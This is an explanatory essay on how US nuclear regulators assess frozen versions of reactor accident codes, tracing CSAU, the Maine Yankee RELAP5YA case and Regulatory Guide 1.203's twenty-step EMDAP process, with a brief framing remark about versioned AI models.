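# From CSAU to Regulatory Guide 1.203: how nuclear regulators assess a fixed code version, and what that means for AI models that keep changing

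## Reactor accident codes and the CSAU method of 1989

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, issued Regulatory Guide 1.203 in December 2005. The guide sets out the Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Process (EMDAP), a procedure for building and judging the computer models that predict how a reactor would behave in an accident. EMDAP grew out of an older NRC method, Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), which dates from 1988 and 1989. Both methods depend on people judging one fixed version of a program. This limitation is more serious for AI models, which developers revise often, because users may soon have a different version from the one that was assessed.

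Regulators rely on calculation because nobody can break the main pipe of a full-size power reactor to see whether the fuel survives. Engineers run experiments in smaller facilities instead. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988), the developers' overview of CSAU, warns that the results do not transfer directly to a full-size plant. Engineers therefore have to use a computer program to apply what they learn from the small experiments to the large plant, and the regulator has to decide how far to trust the program.

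### The accident and the temperature limit

The loss-of-coolant accident, or LOCA, shaped this field. The federal rule on it is section 50.46 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46). The current online text, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, defines a LOCA as a hypothetical accident in which a broken pipe lets cooling water escape faster than the plant's normal make-up system can replace it. The largest break that analysts must consider is a "double-ended rupture" of the biggest pipe in the cooling system, in which the pipe is cut clean through and water pours from both ends.

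The chain reaction stops early in such an accident, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets inside long, thin metal tubes called cladding. After a large break, most of the water flashes to steam and escapes within tens of seconds. Engineers call this phase blowdown. The emergency core cooling system then pumps in fresh water, which fills the bottom of the reactor vessel and rises through the hot core in a phase called reflood. After a small break, the accident unfolds more slowly, so steam and water have time to separate, and different processes determine whether the core stays covered. For a long time, analysts used separate codes for the two cases.

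The rule limits the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature that the tubes reach at any point, to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). At such temperatures the zirconium in the cladding reacts quickly with steam. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen, and the oxygen that the metal takes up makes it brittle, so that a tube may shatter when cold water finally reaches it. A later proposal to revise the limits, NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, followed research that had found further ways for cladding to turn brittle in a LOCA. Four more criteria accompany the temperature limit:

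- oxidation may nowhere consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness;
- the hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
- the core must keep a shape that water can cool;
- cooling must continue for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

The 2,200 °F limit applies to a *calculated* accident. Operators cannot confirm by measurement that a plant meets it, so the NRC's confidence that a plant meets the limit can be no greater than its confidence in the calculation.

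### Codes and evaluation models

In reactor safety, a code is a computer program that calculates how a reactor behaves. The NRC developed several of its own, including TRAC and RELAP5. *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (Regulatory Guide 1.157, 1989), the NRC's guide to realistic accident calculation, describes the structure they share. A code divides the reactor's vessel and pipes into volumes, called nodes, and divides time into short steps. For each node and step, it solves equations for the conservation of mass, energy and momentum.

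Those equations do not determine how much heat passes from a hot rod into the surrounding steam, or how strongly fast-moving steam drags droplets along with it. Closure relations supply these quantities. Many of them are correlations, which are equations whose constants come from experiments and which hold only over a limited range of conditions.

Closure relations usually come from separate effects tests, which are experiments on one physical process. Integral effects tests show how multiple processes and components interact, usually in a scaled-down plant. Developers know how well a closure relation fits the separate effects test behind it. But Wu, Xie and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* that users no longer know how accurate the relation is once it is built into a large code and applied under other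 conditions. Integral tests help, but a code can match one because two of its errors happen to cancel.

The NRC approves an evaluation model, which includes more than the code. The eCFR defines it as the "calculational framework" for a LOCA. It includes one or more programs, their mathematical models and assumptions, parameter values, the procedure for handling input and output, and any part of the analysis that engineers do outside the programs. Two companies can therefore run the same version of RELAP5 and have different evaluation models. An analyst can also change an evaluation model without changing the program, by choosing another option or input value.

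### Two ways to satisfy the rule

When the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted 10 CFR 50.46 in January 1974 after long public hearings, engineers knew much less about how emergency cooling would perform than they later would. The agency therefore required conservative assumptions, and Appendix K to the regulations lists the features that a conservative evaluation model must have. For example, analysts must assume 1.2 times the decay heat given by the industry standard of the time. They must also assume that the reaction between cladding and steam never runs short of steam, a provision that is still in the eCFR. An early study cited by Boyack and colleagues removed five conservative assumptions one after another and recalculated the accident each time. Together, the five assumptions accounted for about 700 °F (390 °C) of the peak cladding temperature during reflood but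 had little effect on the earlier peak during blowdown.

By the 1980s, experiments had shown that real cladding temperatures would be far below the Appendix K figures, and some plants were operating under restrictions that came from the method of calculation. The NRC thought the requirements also diverted engineers from safety-relevant work to analyses based on assumptions known to be unphysical. In September 1988 the agency amended the rule and published its reasons in the Federal Register (1988), the government's official journal.

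The amendment also allows applicants to use a realistic evaluation model, also called "best-estimate", if they quantify its uncertainty. They must compare the model with experimental data, identify the uncertainties in the method and the inputs, and show a "high level of probability" that the results stay within the criteria. The NRC considered the 95th percentile high enough, so the analyst looks for a temperature that the true peak has a 95% chance of not exceeding and compares it with the limit of 2,200 °F. The agency acknowledged that such complex calculations do not allow a fully rigorous probability, and it asked applicants to state their simplifying assumptions so that its staff could judge them.

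One commenter objected that the rule was illegal because it served only to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The Commission replied in the Federal Register that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and may be reduced as uncertainty falls, and that resources spent on unnecessary margin could do more for safety elsewhere. The same commenter objected that full-scale data were still missing on emergency core cooling bypass, in which injected water flows around the vessel and out through the break before reaching the core. The Commission answered that one full-scale test had already shown more margin than the small-scale tests had suggested, and that applicants would have to account for any remaining uncertainty.

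These answers are reasonable, but they depend heavily on the estimate of uncertainty. Very conservative prescribed assumptions also protect against errors that nobody has noticed. For example, research had shown that the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a heat transfer equation on Appendix K's list, could overstate how well the coolant removes heat. In the 1988 rule, the NRC removed the correlation from the list but let companies keep using it in already-approved models, because those models were still very conservative overall. A realistic model has much less margin to absorb such a defect, so its developers have to find it, estimate its effect and add that effect to the result.

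The NRC kept Appendix K as an alternative with no time limit, reasoning that large breaks are so improbable that the choice between the two routes makes little difference to public risk. Both routes were still in force in July 2026. On July 1, the NRC (2026) proposed a package of changes, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would add alternative emergency cooling criteria that plants could apply to use. The package was not yet final in late October, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that a different rule had become the first major change to the reactor regulations under the executive order that led to both.

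### How CSAU works

The amended rule required an uncertainty estimate that hardly anyone had produced before for a calculation of this size. With CSAU, the NRC showed that such an estimate could be made and gave its staff a tool for auditing the estimates companies submitted. Boyack and colleagues divide the method into three elements and fourteen steps.

**Requirements and code capabilities (steps 1 to 6).** The analyst specifies the accident scenario (step 1) and the plant (step 2), since a code may model one accident well and another badly. In step 3, experts list the physical processes that would occur and rank them by their effect on the safety criteria. The resulting phenomena identification and ranking table keeps the work manageable, because nobody has the resources to quantify the uncertainty of every process in a reactor.

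Step 4 selects a "frozen" code, roughly a version that stays unchanged, so that later changes cannot undermine conclusions already drawn and any change can be traced. Step 5 provides the code's documentation, which includes the user manual and guide, reports of earlier assessments, and a then-new kind of document that records each closure relation's origin, supporting data, accuracy and applicability at power-plant scale. CSAU assumed that a code with this documentation already existed. In step 6 the analyst compares what the scenario requires with what the code can do, and notes the deficiencies.

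**Assessment and ranging of parameters (steps 7 to 10).** In step 7, the analyst sets up the assessment matrix, which pairs the important phenomena with the tests used to check the code. The matrix must include both separate effects and integral effects tests. In step 8, the analyst decides how to divide the plant into nodes, and should use the same scheme for the experiments. If the experiments were divided more finely, the code's accuracy on them would be weak evidence of its accuracy for the plant.

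In step 9, the analyst runs the frozen code on the chosen tests and expresses the differences between its results and the measurements as a bias (a consistent error in one direction) and a spread around it. In step 10, the analyst checks whether the error changes with size. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory did this by comparing TRAC with bypass experiments that ranged from one-fifteenth of full scale to full scale. The code predicted that too much emergency water would reach the bottom of the vessel at the smaller scales and too little at full scale, so correcting it to fit the small experiments would have made it less accurate for the plant.

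**Sensitivity and uncertainty analyses (steps 11 to 14).** Step 11 estimates the effect of uncertainty that does not come from the code, such as uncertainty about the state of the fuel when the pipe breaks, which depends on how long the fuel has been in use and on manufacturing tolerances. In step 12 the analyst varies the uncertain quantities in the plant calculation and records how much the peak cladding temperature changes. Step 13 combines the contributions. CSAU does not prescribe a method for this, so the analyst may add them, take a root mean square or use some other technique, but has to justify the choice.

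Some effects resist this treatment, because data are scarce or the code has no model for them. For these the analyst estimates separate biases, where necessary by bounding calculations, and adds them on top. If *T*₉₅ is the 95th percentile from the combined uncertainties and *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the separate biases, the figure to compare with the limit is

*T*₉₅ + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ 2,200 °F.

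Step 14 states the total uncertainty, for instance as an error band around the calculated temperature.

The NRC published the full demonstration, for a large break in a Westinghouse plant with four cooling loops, in December 1989 as *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*. Outside reviewers had been generally favourable the year before, though some doubted that the NRC could extend the method to small breaks and to reflood. The method also relies on expert judgement throughout, above all in the step 3 ranking, because a process that the experts wrongly rank low gets little further scrutiny. Boyack and colleagues defend this reliance on the grounds that the judgements are on record and open to outside review.

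### Which documents bind

A regulation such as 10 CFR 50.46 is law, and the NRC can restrict a reactor's operation if the plant's cooling analysis does not conform to it. A regulatory guide has less force, since it describes one way of complying that the NRC's staff will accept. The NRC prints on its guides that they "are not substitutes for regulations, and compliance with them is not required." A company may comply in another way if it gives the NRC enough basis for its decision. A company that follows the guide still has to show that a listed method suits its plant. CSAU had even less force when it appeared, because the NRC said in the Federal Register notice of 1988 that companies did not have to use it or model their own methods on it.

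The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.203 together with a new Section 15.0.2 of its standard review plan, on the same subject. According to the announcement, NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2006), the guide is for people who develop methods, and the plan is for the agency's own staff who review them.

The voluntary documents matter more in practice than their legal status suggests. When Westinghouse submitted a realistic method for large breaks, the Idaho laboratory that reviewed it for the NRC checked it against the rule, Regulatory Guide 1.157 and CSAU. A developer may depart from the guidance, but it has to persuade reviewers who use it. Evaluation models that the NRC had approved before Regulatory Guide 1.203 remained acceptable without revision.

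## Maine Yankee and the misapplied code that led to the guide

The NRC began work on Regulatory Guide 1.203 after a failure of oversight at the Maine Yankee nuclear plant. The plant's analysts had used an approved code, RELAP5YA, without meeting the conditions of its approval. The NRC did not notice until it received anonymous allegations in December 1995.

### Higher power and a new code

Maine Yankee Atomic Power Company received its operating licence in September 1972. The licence capped the reactor's heat output at 2,440 megawatts thermal (MWt). The NRC raised the cap to 2,630 MWt in 1978 and to 2,700 MWt in July 1989. A reactor at higher power produces more decay heat after it shuts down, so the emergency cooling system has more heat to remove. *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee* (Thompson, 1997), which gave the NRC's commissioners a staff history of the case,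 shows that the company justified all three power levels with the same emergency cooling model, from the manufacturer Combustion Engineering.

The NRC's rules had treated a large break as the worst case, but after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the agency's staff worried that a small break might be worse. In 1980 the NRC asked every plant to justify its small-break method or submit a revised one. Within a year of the method's approval, each plant was to use it to submit a plant-specific calculation. Yankee Atomic Electric Company, which performed Maine Yankee's accident analyses, submitted RELAP5YA, its version of the NRC's RELAP code. After a six-year review, the NRC approved the code for Maine Yankee in January 1989, subject to twelve conditions.

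The plant's own calculation should have followed. Instead, on May 8, 1989, the NRC's project manager for Maine Yankee wrote to the company that the item was closed. The letter cited a telephone call three days earlier, in which a company employee said that the program was operational and that Maine Yankee would use it for the next load of fuel. Two months later the NRC approved operation at 2,700 MWt.

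Maine Yankee did not use RELAP5YA for that fuel load. Yankee Atomic had trouble building a model that met the conservative requirements of Appendix K, and did not finish one until June 1993. The plant relied on this model for its fourteenth operating cycle (the period between two refuellings), from October 1993 to January 1995, and the company proposed to use it again for the fifteenth.

### The allegations and the order of January 1996

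The NRC summarised the allegations, with its response, in the Federal Register (1996). They included three charges:

- Yankee Atomic had knowingly performed inadequate analyses in support of both power increases, and its managers knew that the emergency cooling system would fail the requirements at 2,630 and 2,700 MWt if they evaluated it with RELAP5YA.
- Deliberate misrepresentations to the NRC had helped the company to obtain the 2,700 MWt limit.
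- Yankee Atomic had left the heat of the steam generators out of a calculation of pressure in the containment, the strong building around the reactor, to hide the possibility that the pressure would exceed the design limit.

The allegations raised no concern about operation at the original 2,440 MWt.

The plant had been shut since February 1995 for refuelling and repairs, so the NRC could investigate before it restarted. A team spent four days at Yankee Atomic's headquarters in Massachusetts, with two employees of the State of Maine as observers. The team reviewed the technical work and left the question of wrongdoing to others.

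The team found that Maine Yankee had not met five of the twelve approval conditions. The company had not justified its code options, its input data, or how its model divided the steam generators into nodes. It also had not justified the nodes it used for the core region when the water level fell below the top of the core. It had not submitted the required studies of how the time step and break size affected the results, including a study that identified the worst small break. The analysis for the fifteenth cycle also used different nodes and time steps from those the NRC had reviewed in 1989.

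These conditions covered work that the NRC could not do when it approved RELAP5YA as a general tool. For instance, whether a division into nodes is adequate depends on the plant and the accident. The NRC had left such questions to be answered in the plant's own submission, but then closed the item without receiving one.

On January 3, 1996, the NRC ordered Maine Yankee to stay at or below 2,440 MWt until it had approved a proper small-break analysis. The agency also lowered the permitted pressure inside the containment during normal operation from 3 to 2 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. The company calculated that if the pressure started at 2 pounds, it would peak at 54.8 in an accident, just under the design limit of 55. If it started at 3, the peak would have exceeded the limit. The building could withstand more than the design limit, since it had passed a test at 63 pounds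 after construction.

The NRC gave several reasons for considering 2,440 MWt safe without an acceptable RELAP5YA analysis. Large breaks and other events set the plant's operating limits, and the company had analysed these events with approved methods at up to 2,700 MWt. An older small-break calculation, also by an approved method, had given a peak cladding temperature of 1,348 °F (731 °C) at 2,630 MWt, far below the 2,200 °F limit. The cut in power added some margin for errors in the small-break model.

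Henry Myers, a Maine resident who wrote repeatedly to the NRC, asked what analysis showed that a 10% cut in power made up for the missing work. The agency's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, replied that its staff had judged the cut necessary to allow for uncertainty, and that the company's later evaluation had confirmed a substantial margin (NRC, 1997). She added that the Commission and its staff had discussed the order only orally and had kept no record. The old calculation supported the decision well, but the NRC chose the size of the cut by judgement, returning the plant to its original licensed power.

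### What went wrong in the calculations

Under 10 CFR 50.46, a plant must calculate enough breaks of different sizes and locations to be confident that it has included the worst one. NRC's *Notice of Violation* (1998) explains how Maine Yankee did not meet this requirement. The NRC had approved RELAP5YA for breaks of up to 0.7 square feet, or a round hole about 11 inches (29 cm) across. When Yankee Atomic tried to calculate a break of 0.35 square feet, or 8 inches across, the calculation stopped after the safety injection tanks began to add water to the reactor, because the code could no longer converge on a numerical solution.

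Yankee Atomic had a separate model for large breaks. In 1996 it showed that this model could run for breaks as small as 0.6 square feet, but nobody had compared the model's small-break results with suitable experiments. The plant therefore had no acceptable model for breaks between 0.35 and at least 0.6 square feet.

Yankee Atomic's engineers believed the gap did not matter. The highest cladding temperature they calculated was for a break of 0.15 square feet, and it fell steadily for larger breaks, so they concluded they had passed the worst case. The NRC found this unreasonable. The earlier Combustion Engineering model, which the plant had used for about 20 years, put the worst small break at about 0.5 square feet, inside the gap. The RELAP5YA results also oscillated more and more as the break approached 0.35 square feet, which made the downward trend poor evidence about larger breaks. Duke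 Engineering & Services, which had bought the Yankee Atomic group that did the work, acknowledged that analysts normally run a new code at regularly spaced break sizes across the whole range.

After much further review, Maine Yankee showed that large breaks set the plant's operating limits anyway, so the gap had no actual safety consequence. But the company had operated the plant for 15 months without knowing this.

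Another error concerned how much of the injected water bypasses the core. The NRC described it in a December 1997 demand for information to Yankee Atomic and Duke. The demand is in the public file with a letter from Snowe (1998), a US senator from Maine. Yankee Atomic had used the Alb-Chambre correlation, an equation fitted to experiments, to estimate the penetration factor. This is the fraction of injected water that gets down the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap inside the vessel wall, to the bottom of the vessel. The factor must lie between 0 (all the water bypasses the core) and 1 (none does).

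Yankee Atomic used penetration factors between 0.96 and 1. According to the NRC, a correct application of the correlation would have given between −0.67 and −0.78. A negative fraction of water is physically impossible, so the agency suspected further errors in how the engineers had applied the correlation. The model also divided the downcomer into two halves joined by a single flow path, and the engineers had used the penetration factors to set that path's resistance. They gave it a loss coefficient of 600, a thousand times the original model's 0.6, so little water could cross from the intact side to the side with the broken pipe. The NRC concluded in 1997 that the model overpredicted how well the core would be cooled.

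The correlation and the loss coefficient belonged to the plant model that Yankee Atomic built with RELAP5YA, so the NRC could not have found either error by reading the code. Even the failure at 0.35 square feet appeared only when someone ran the code on this plant.

In a third case, Yankee Atomic used the code in an evaluation model that the NRC had not approved. The NRC had approved RELAP5YA for Maine Yankee only as an Appendix K model. In January 1993, after steam generator pressure at the plant had fallen below the value assumed in its accident analysis, the company used a best-estimate version to evaluate the effect. This version used a newer decay heat standard, without the required extra 20%, and a different method for the flow through the break. The manager of the Yankee Atomic group later told investigators that he did not believe it would be acceptable for licensing.

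### The inquiries of 1996

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency itself, issued a report on May 8, 1996, seven years after the close-out letter. It found that Maine Yankee had not reported its modifications to RELAP5YA, or its problems with the code, as 10 CFR 50.46 requires. The rule allows a company to correct or change an approved model without asking first, but the company must report the changes to the NRC at least once a year. Without these reports, the agency cannot tell whether the code in use is still the code it reviewed. Halper (1996) wrote in the *Maine Times* that, according to the Inspector General, the company's engineers knew the code was faulty and did not contact the NRC.

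Most of the findings concerned the NRC's own staff. They had reviewed RELAP5YA separately from its application to the plant, although they normally reviewed the two together. Nobody had followed up on the approval conditions, so the staff did not know until December 1995 that the company had failed to meet five of them. The project manager had closed the small-break item without the usual technical review, and none of the staff who received copies of the letter questioned it. The agency had no formal system for tracking what companies had promised. One former project manager told the Inspector General that he avoided taking notes of conversations with companies and destroyed any he did take.

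Jackson ordered an independent safety assessment of the whole plant in response to the Inspector General's report and the concerns of Maine's governor, Angus King. A team of 25, including three representatives of the state, worked through the summer, and the NRC announced the results in October in *Independent Safety Assessment of Maine Yankee Rates Operations Adequate with Significant Weaknesses* (1996). The team judged the safety margins adequate at 2,440 MWt but did not conclude that the plant could run safely at 2,700 MWt, and the company had not shown that it could. Jackson traced the weaknesses to pressure to contain costs and to complacency about finding problems.

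The team also examined the codes that Yankee Atomic used for accidents other than LOCAs, and a small panel of outside experts reviewed the team's findings. One panel member, Wolf (1996), gave his personal conclusions in *Peer Review of Maine Yankee Independent Safety Assessment Team Findings*. He found the company's work very good to excellent where it had an economic payoff, such as predicting how power is distributed across the core, but seemingly only satisfactory for safety analysis of the whole system. He thought Yankee Atomic treated RETRAN, a widely used code for reactor transients, too much as a "black box", and that errors in the code and questionable results had gone undetected.

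Wolf also criticized Yankee Atomic's control of code versions. The company had no procedure for reviewing a new version or comparing its results with those of the previous one. It still relied heavily on comparisons with experiments and other codes from two decades earlier, but it could not repeat the calculations for some older versions because engineers had documented the input files too poorly to reconstruct them.

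A group of NRC staff looked at how the agency reviewed codes in general and issued its findings in December 1996, in NRC's *Report of the Maine Yankee Lessons Learned Task Group* (1996). With help from a contractor, the group went back through the reviews of 14 emergency cooling methods from reactor and fuel suppliers and several from power companies. It found that the reviewers' questions had been numerous and detailed, but it also found weaknesses in what surrounded the reviews:

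- **No standard format.** The NRC gave no guidance on the form or content of topical reports, the documents in which companies submit a method for approval, so each company organised them in its own way.
- **Missing sample applications.** Two methods had turned out to have problems after approval: RELAP5YA and a large-break model from the fuel supplier Siemens. Companies had supplied a sample application with every method the group examined except these two.
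- **Unchecked conditions.** The group found no record that the staff had ever verified whether companies met the conditions in their approvals. Inspectors had looked at 26 analyses for new fuel loads since 1994, but had not concentrated on emergency cooling models.
- **No catalogue of codes.** The NRC kept no coordinated list of the codes it had approved, or of the limits on each approval. Its staff relied on memory and on whatever documents they could retrieve.

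The finding about sample applications rests on only two cases, and the group said only that the omission may have contributed to the problems. The finding is still plausible, because preparing a sample application would have meant running RELAP5YA on a real plant model before the NRC approved the code. The group recommended that the NRC require sample applications, write a standard guide to format and content, keep a catalogue of codes, and check during inspections whether companies were meeting the conditions.

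### The enforcement decision of 1998

In September 1996, the NRC's Office of Investigations concluded that Maine Yankee had wilfully failed to use RELAP5YA when it should have, and that Maine Yankee and Yankee Atomic had wilfully failed to apply it properly in 1993. In its December 1997 demand for information, the NRC also criticized Yankee Atomic's technical report on the 1993 analysis. The report said its calculations covered a complete range of break sizes, and noted that the run at 0.35 square feet "terminated". The NRC thought a non-specialist reader would not take this to mean that the code had failed, and it described the report as concealing the gap.

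The NRC met Maine Yankee in private in April 1998 and issued its decision in October. By then its staff had changed their reading of the same technical report. They thought the report made it clear that Maine Yankee had not tried to hide its inability to analyse the whole range, and they attributed the violations to poor judgement. They accepted that people at both companies had believed in good faith that they had found the worst break.

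The decision lists six violations in the small-break analyses. The NRC classified the two about the range of breaks together as Severity Level II, a very significant regulatory concern. It classified the other four, including the misapplied correlation and the best-estimate model, at the much lower Level IV. It imposed no fine. Maine Yankee had replaced its management and closed the plant permanently in August 1997, and it operated no other reactors.

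The NRC confirmed only part of the informant's allegations. The small-break analyses were inadequate, as alleged, but Yankee Atomic completed the faulty model in 1993, four years after the second power increase. Both increases had relied on the older Combustion Engineering model. The staff did not find that Maine Yankee had wilfully broken the rules on emergency cooling analysis. They still maintained that someone at Maine Yankee had wilfully submitted false information in 1986 about the capacity of a steam valve, but chose not to cite the violation, partly because of its age. None of the three investigations behind the decision concerned the containment calculation.

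The unreported changes to RELAP5YA, which the Inspector General had criticised, are not among the violations either.

### Whether approval conditions bind

The five unmet conditions were central to the January 1996 order, but none of the six violations cited in 1998 was for failing to meet them. The NRC relied instead on the text of its regulations and the plant's licence. For example, the technical specifications, which are part of the licence, named RELAP5YA, so the NRC cited the company for using the Combustion Engineering code in the thirteenth cycle.

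The case had raised doubts about whether the NRC could enforce conditions set in its safety evaluations. Halper (1996) reported that in June 1996 Maine Yankee was claiming it had never been obliged to obey the federal regulation on the code. The NRC task group acknowledged that the legal status of the conditions was now in question. A safety evaluation is the staff's written finding on a submission, not a regulation or part of a licence, so a condition that appears only there may have no legal force.

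By the end of 1996, NRC managers had told the technical staff to stop imposing conditions in safety evaluations of topical reports. Instead, the company that submitted a method would have to commit to any restriction the approval depended on, and the NRC would list those commitments in its approval letter and safety evaluation. This only partly solved the problem, because the agency's lawyers had warned that a company's commitment also lacked legal force unless the NRC imposed it by order or wrote it into a licence. By then, many licences listed the approved methods that a plant could use, but the task group sampled the NRC's approvals of such licences and found no mention of the conditions attached to each method.

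The position that emerged later is that a restriction binds only if it is written into the model's approved description. This fits 10 CFR 50.46, which requires a plant to use an acceptable evaluation model and counts the procedure for using the codes as part of that model. If the description of a small-break model limits it to breaks below 0.35 square feet, an analyst who applies it to a larger break is no longer using the approved model, and the NRC can cite the regulation. The developer has to state the model's limits in its own documents, where later users are also more likely to see them.

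### From the lessons-learned report to the guide

The NRC took nine years to turn the task group's recommendation for a standard guide into Regulatory Guide 1.203. ACRS's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120 and Standard Review Plan Section 15.0.2* (2002), a letter from the advisory committee to the agency's head of staff, traces the project to the lessons-learned report and to the committee's own review of the AP600, a Westinghouse reactor design. The AP600 has passive emergency cooling, which relies on natural forces such as gravity instead of pumps. The company at Maine Yankee had misapplied a code to an existing plant, whereas the AP600 raised the question of how to judge codes for a plant that nobody had yet built.

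The staff drafted the guide and the matching section of the standard review plan together. A subcommittee of the ACRS discussed them with the staff three times between December 1998 and April 2000. It considered the review plan section ready for public comment, but thought the draft guide, DG-1096, "needed substantial improvement". The full committee met the staff in May 2000. Its executive director then told the agency that the committee did not object to publication (Larkins, 2000, *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1096, "Transient and Accident Analysis Methods"*), and the NRC published both drafts for comment.

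Companies objected mainly to the burden of DG-1096, which described a full process for developing and assessing an evaluation model. They asked how much of the process applied to a small change in a method the NRC had already approved, and suggested that they should be able to submit less in such cases. After a workshop with the industry, the staff revised the guide as DG-1120 and added a section on a graded approach, which lets a developer reduce the process to suit the change.

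The ACRS reviewed the new draft in September 2002 and agreed with the graded approach. It saw no need to change the rest of the guide, which was largely the same as before. It asked only that the staff first remove some minor inconsistencies between the guide and the review plan, and it urged them to move quickly because several codes were already under review or soon would be. The NRC issued DG-1120 for comment in 2003 and the final guide in December 2005.

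## The twenty steps of Regulatory Guide 1.203

Norman Lauben of the NRC's research office presented his draft of the guide, DG-1096, to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) in May 2000. Committee member Graham Wallis asked how it related to CSAU, which had taken 13 person-years of work and which he had been persuaded to sign off on. According to the transcript, NRC's *472nd Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2000), Lauben answered that CSAU was meant to show how to estimate the uncertainty of a realistic calculation, so its developers had spent little effort on the work that comes before. They had assumed from the start that the code was complete and frozen, that its assessment was complete, and that its documentation was complete and correct.

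Lauben added that "many of these assumptions may not be true". The assumption about documentation had failed in the original CSAU study, where people complained that the code's documents were out of date. The NRC's later assessment of a code for the AP600 had also begun by assuming that nobody would question the code itself.

### From assumptions to things a developer must show

EMDAP turns each of the four assumptions into work that a developer does and the NRC can check:

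- **A complete code.** The developer works out what the code must be able to model (step 3), builds or adapts it accordingly (steps 10 to 12), and shows that its basic equations suit the accident (step 16).
- **An assessed code.** The developer gathers test data (steps 5 to 9) and compares the code with them (steps 13 to 19).
- **A frozen code.** The development plan in step 10 includes configuration control, and the NRC's reviewers expect every assessment calculation to come from the version submitted.
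- **A documented code.** Documentation accompanies every step, and in step 13 the developer traces each closure relation to its origin.

Lauben's remark about assessment needs some qualification, because steps 7 to 10 of CSAU also compare the code with tests. Those comparisons measure the error of a code that its users have already accepted, whereas the comparisons in EMDAP can also show that the code is unfit and has to change.

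Lauben related the two methods only by element. He thought the first of CSAU's three elements corresponded to the first three of EMDAP's four, and the rest of CSAU to the fourth. Matching the individual steps by their content gives a less tidy result:

| CSAU step | Corresponding EMDAP step |
|---|---|
| 1. Specify the accident | 1 |
| 2. Select the plant | 1 |
| 3. Identify and rank phenomena | 3 and 4 |
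| 4. Select a frozen code | 10 (configuration control) |
| 5. Provide the documentation | 13, and documentation throughout |
| 6. Compare the code's capabilities with the requirements | 13, 16 and 17 |
| 7. Set up the assessment matrix | 5 and 7 |
| 8. Divide the plant and the experiments into nodes | 14 and 18 |
| 9. Measure the code's errors against tests | 9, 14 and 18 |
| 10. Check the effect of scale | 6, 8, 15 and 19 |
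| 11 to 14. Estimate, combine and state the uncertainties | 20 |

Under EMDAP, developers now choose the tests before they develop the model, and they check the code's capabilities afterwards. Steps 2, 11 and 12 have no real counterpart in CSAU, because CSAU used a figure of merit taken from the regulation and a code that already existed.

### Six principles

The guide rests on six principles. The NRC restated them in its review of a method from the Japanese manufacturer Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, NRC's *Advanced Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors*:

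1. Determine the requirements for the evaluation model.
2. Develop an assessment base that fits those requirements.
3. Develop the evaluation model.
4. Assess the adequacy of the evaluation model.
5. Follow an appropriate quality assurance protocol throughout.
6. Provide comprehensive, accurate and up-to-date documentation.

The first four principles are also the four elements of EMDAP, which the guide divides into twenty steps. Quality assurance and documentation apply to every step.

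Lauben's outline of May 2000 put the model second and the assessment base third, and the final guide reverses them. One advantage of the final order is that developers choose the tests before they finish the code, which makes it harder to pick tests that suit it. In practice the two elements overlap, since most developers start from an existing code.

The committee's objections also influenced the process. Wallis complained that DG-1096 came to the code's basic equations far too late. He said that if developers did not have good equations and show that they understood them, "then forget the rest of it". Another member, Thomas Kress, said that the NRC had judged its AP600 code almost entirely by comparing predictions with data, which he considered risky. Lauben agreed, and said that this was why he had added the earlier steps. Their concern was sound, because a code with the wrong equations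 can fit the available data and then fail under conditions that nobody has tested.

Farouk Eltawila, also of the NRC, had the opposite worry, that making CSAU mandatory in detail would discourage new ideas. He wanted the guide to state only what the staff expected. The guide also had to cover many kinds of accident. Lauben counted 31 events in Chapter 15 of the standard review plan, and only two of them, the LOCA and the sudden ejection of a control rod, had their own guides. The twenty steps therefore specify what a developer must establish but mostly leave the technique open.

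The December 2005 edition has stayed in use. The NRC cited it when evaluating a method for accidents other than LOCAs from NuScale Power, a developer of small reactors. NuScale also relied on the guide for a revised LOCA model that the NRC accepted for review in July 2023. The matching section of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* last changed in March 2007.

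### Requirements: steps 1 to 4

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Small Break LOCA Methodology for US-APWR* (2007) is a convenient example because it is organised by the guide's steps. It concerns a large pressurised-water reactor with a heat output of 4,451 MW. In such a reactor, pumps drive water under high pressure through the core and then through the tubes of the steam generators. There it boils water in a separate circuit, the secondary side, and the steam drives the turbine. A "hot leg" carries water from the reactor vessel to each steam generator, and a "cold leg" brings it back.

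In **Step 1**, the developer specifies the purpose of the analysis, the class of accident and the class of plant. Mitsubishi wanted to use the conservative Appendix K approach to show that the US-APWR complied with 10 CFR 50.46. It defined a small break as one of up to 1.0 square foot, the area of a round hole about 13.5 inches (34 cm) across. Westinghouse's FULL SPECTRUM LOCA method, by contrast, is a best-estimate method that covers breaks of every size, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

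The choice of range matters later. When Mitsubishi calculated a range of breaks, the highest temperature in one phase of the accident came from the 1.0-square-foot break, the largest in the range. The small-break model cannot show whether a slightly larger break would be worse, so the large-break model has to cover breaks from exactly that size upward. Maine Yankee had a gap between its two models, and stating the range clearly at step 1 makes such a gap easier to see.

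**Step 2** specifies the figures of merit, the calculated quantities used to judge whether the result is acceptable. Here they come from the regulation, and the main one is the peak cladding temperature. Lauben added this step because engineers may analyse the same accident in the same plant for different reasons. A risk analyst, for example, may only want to know how many pumps have to work for the core to survive. A code could be accurate enough for that purpose but not for predicting the cladding temperature.

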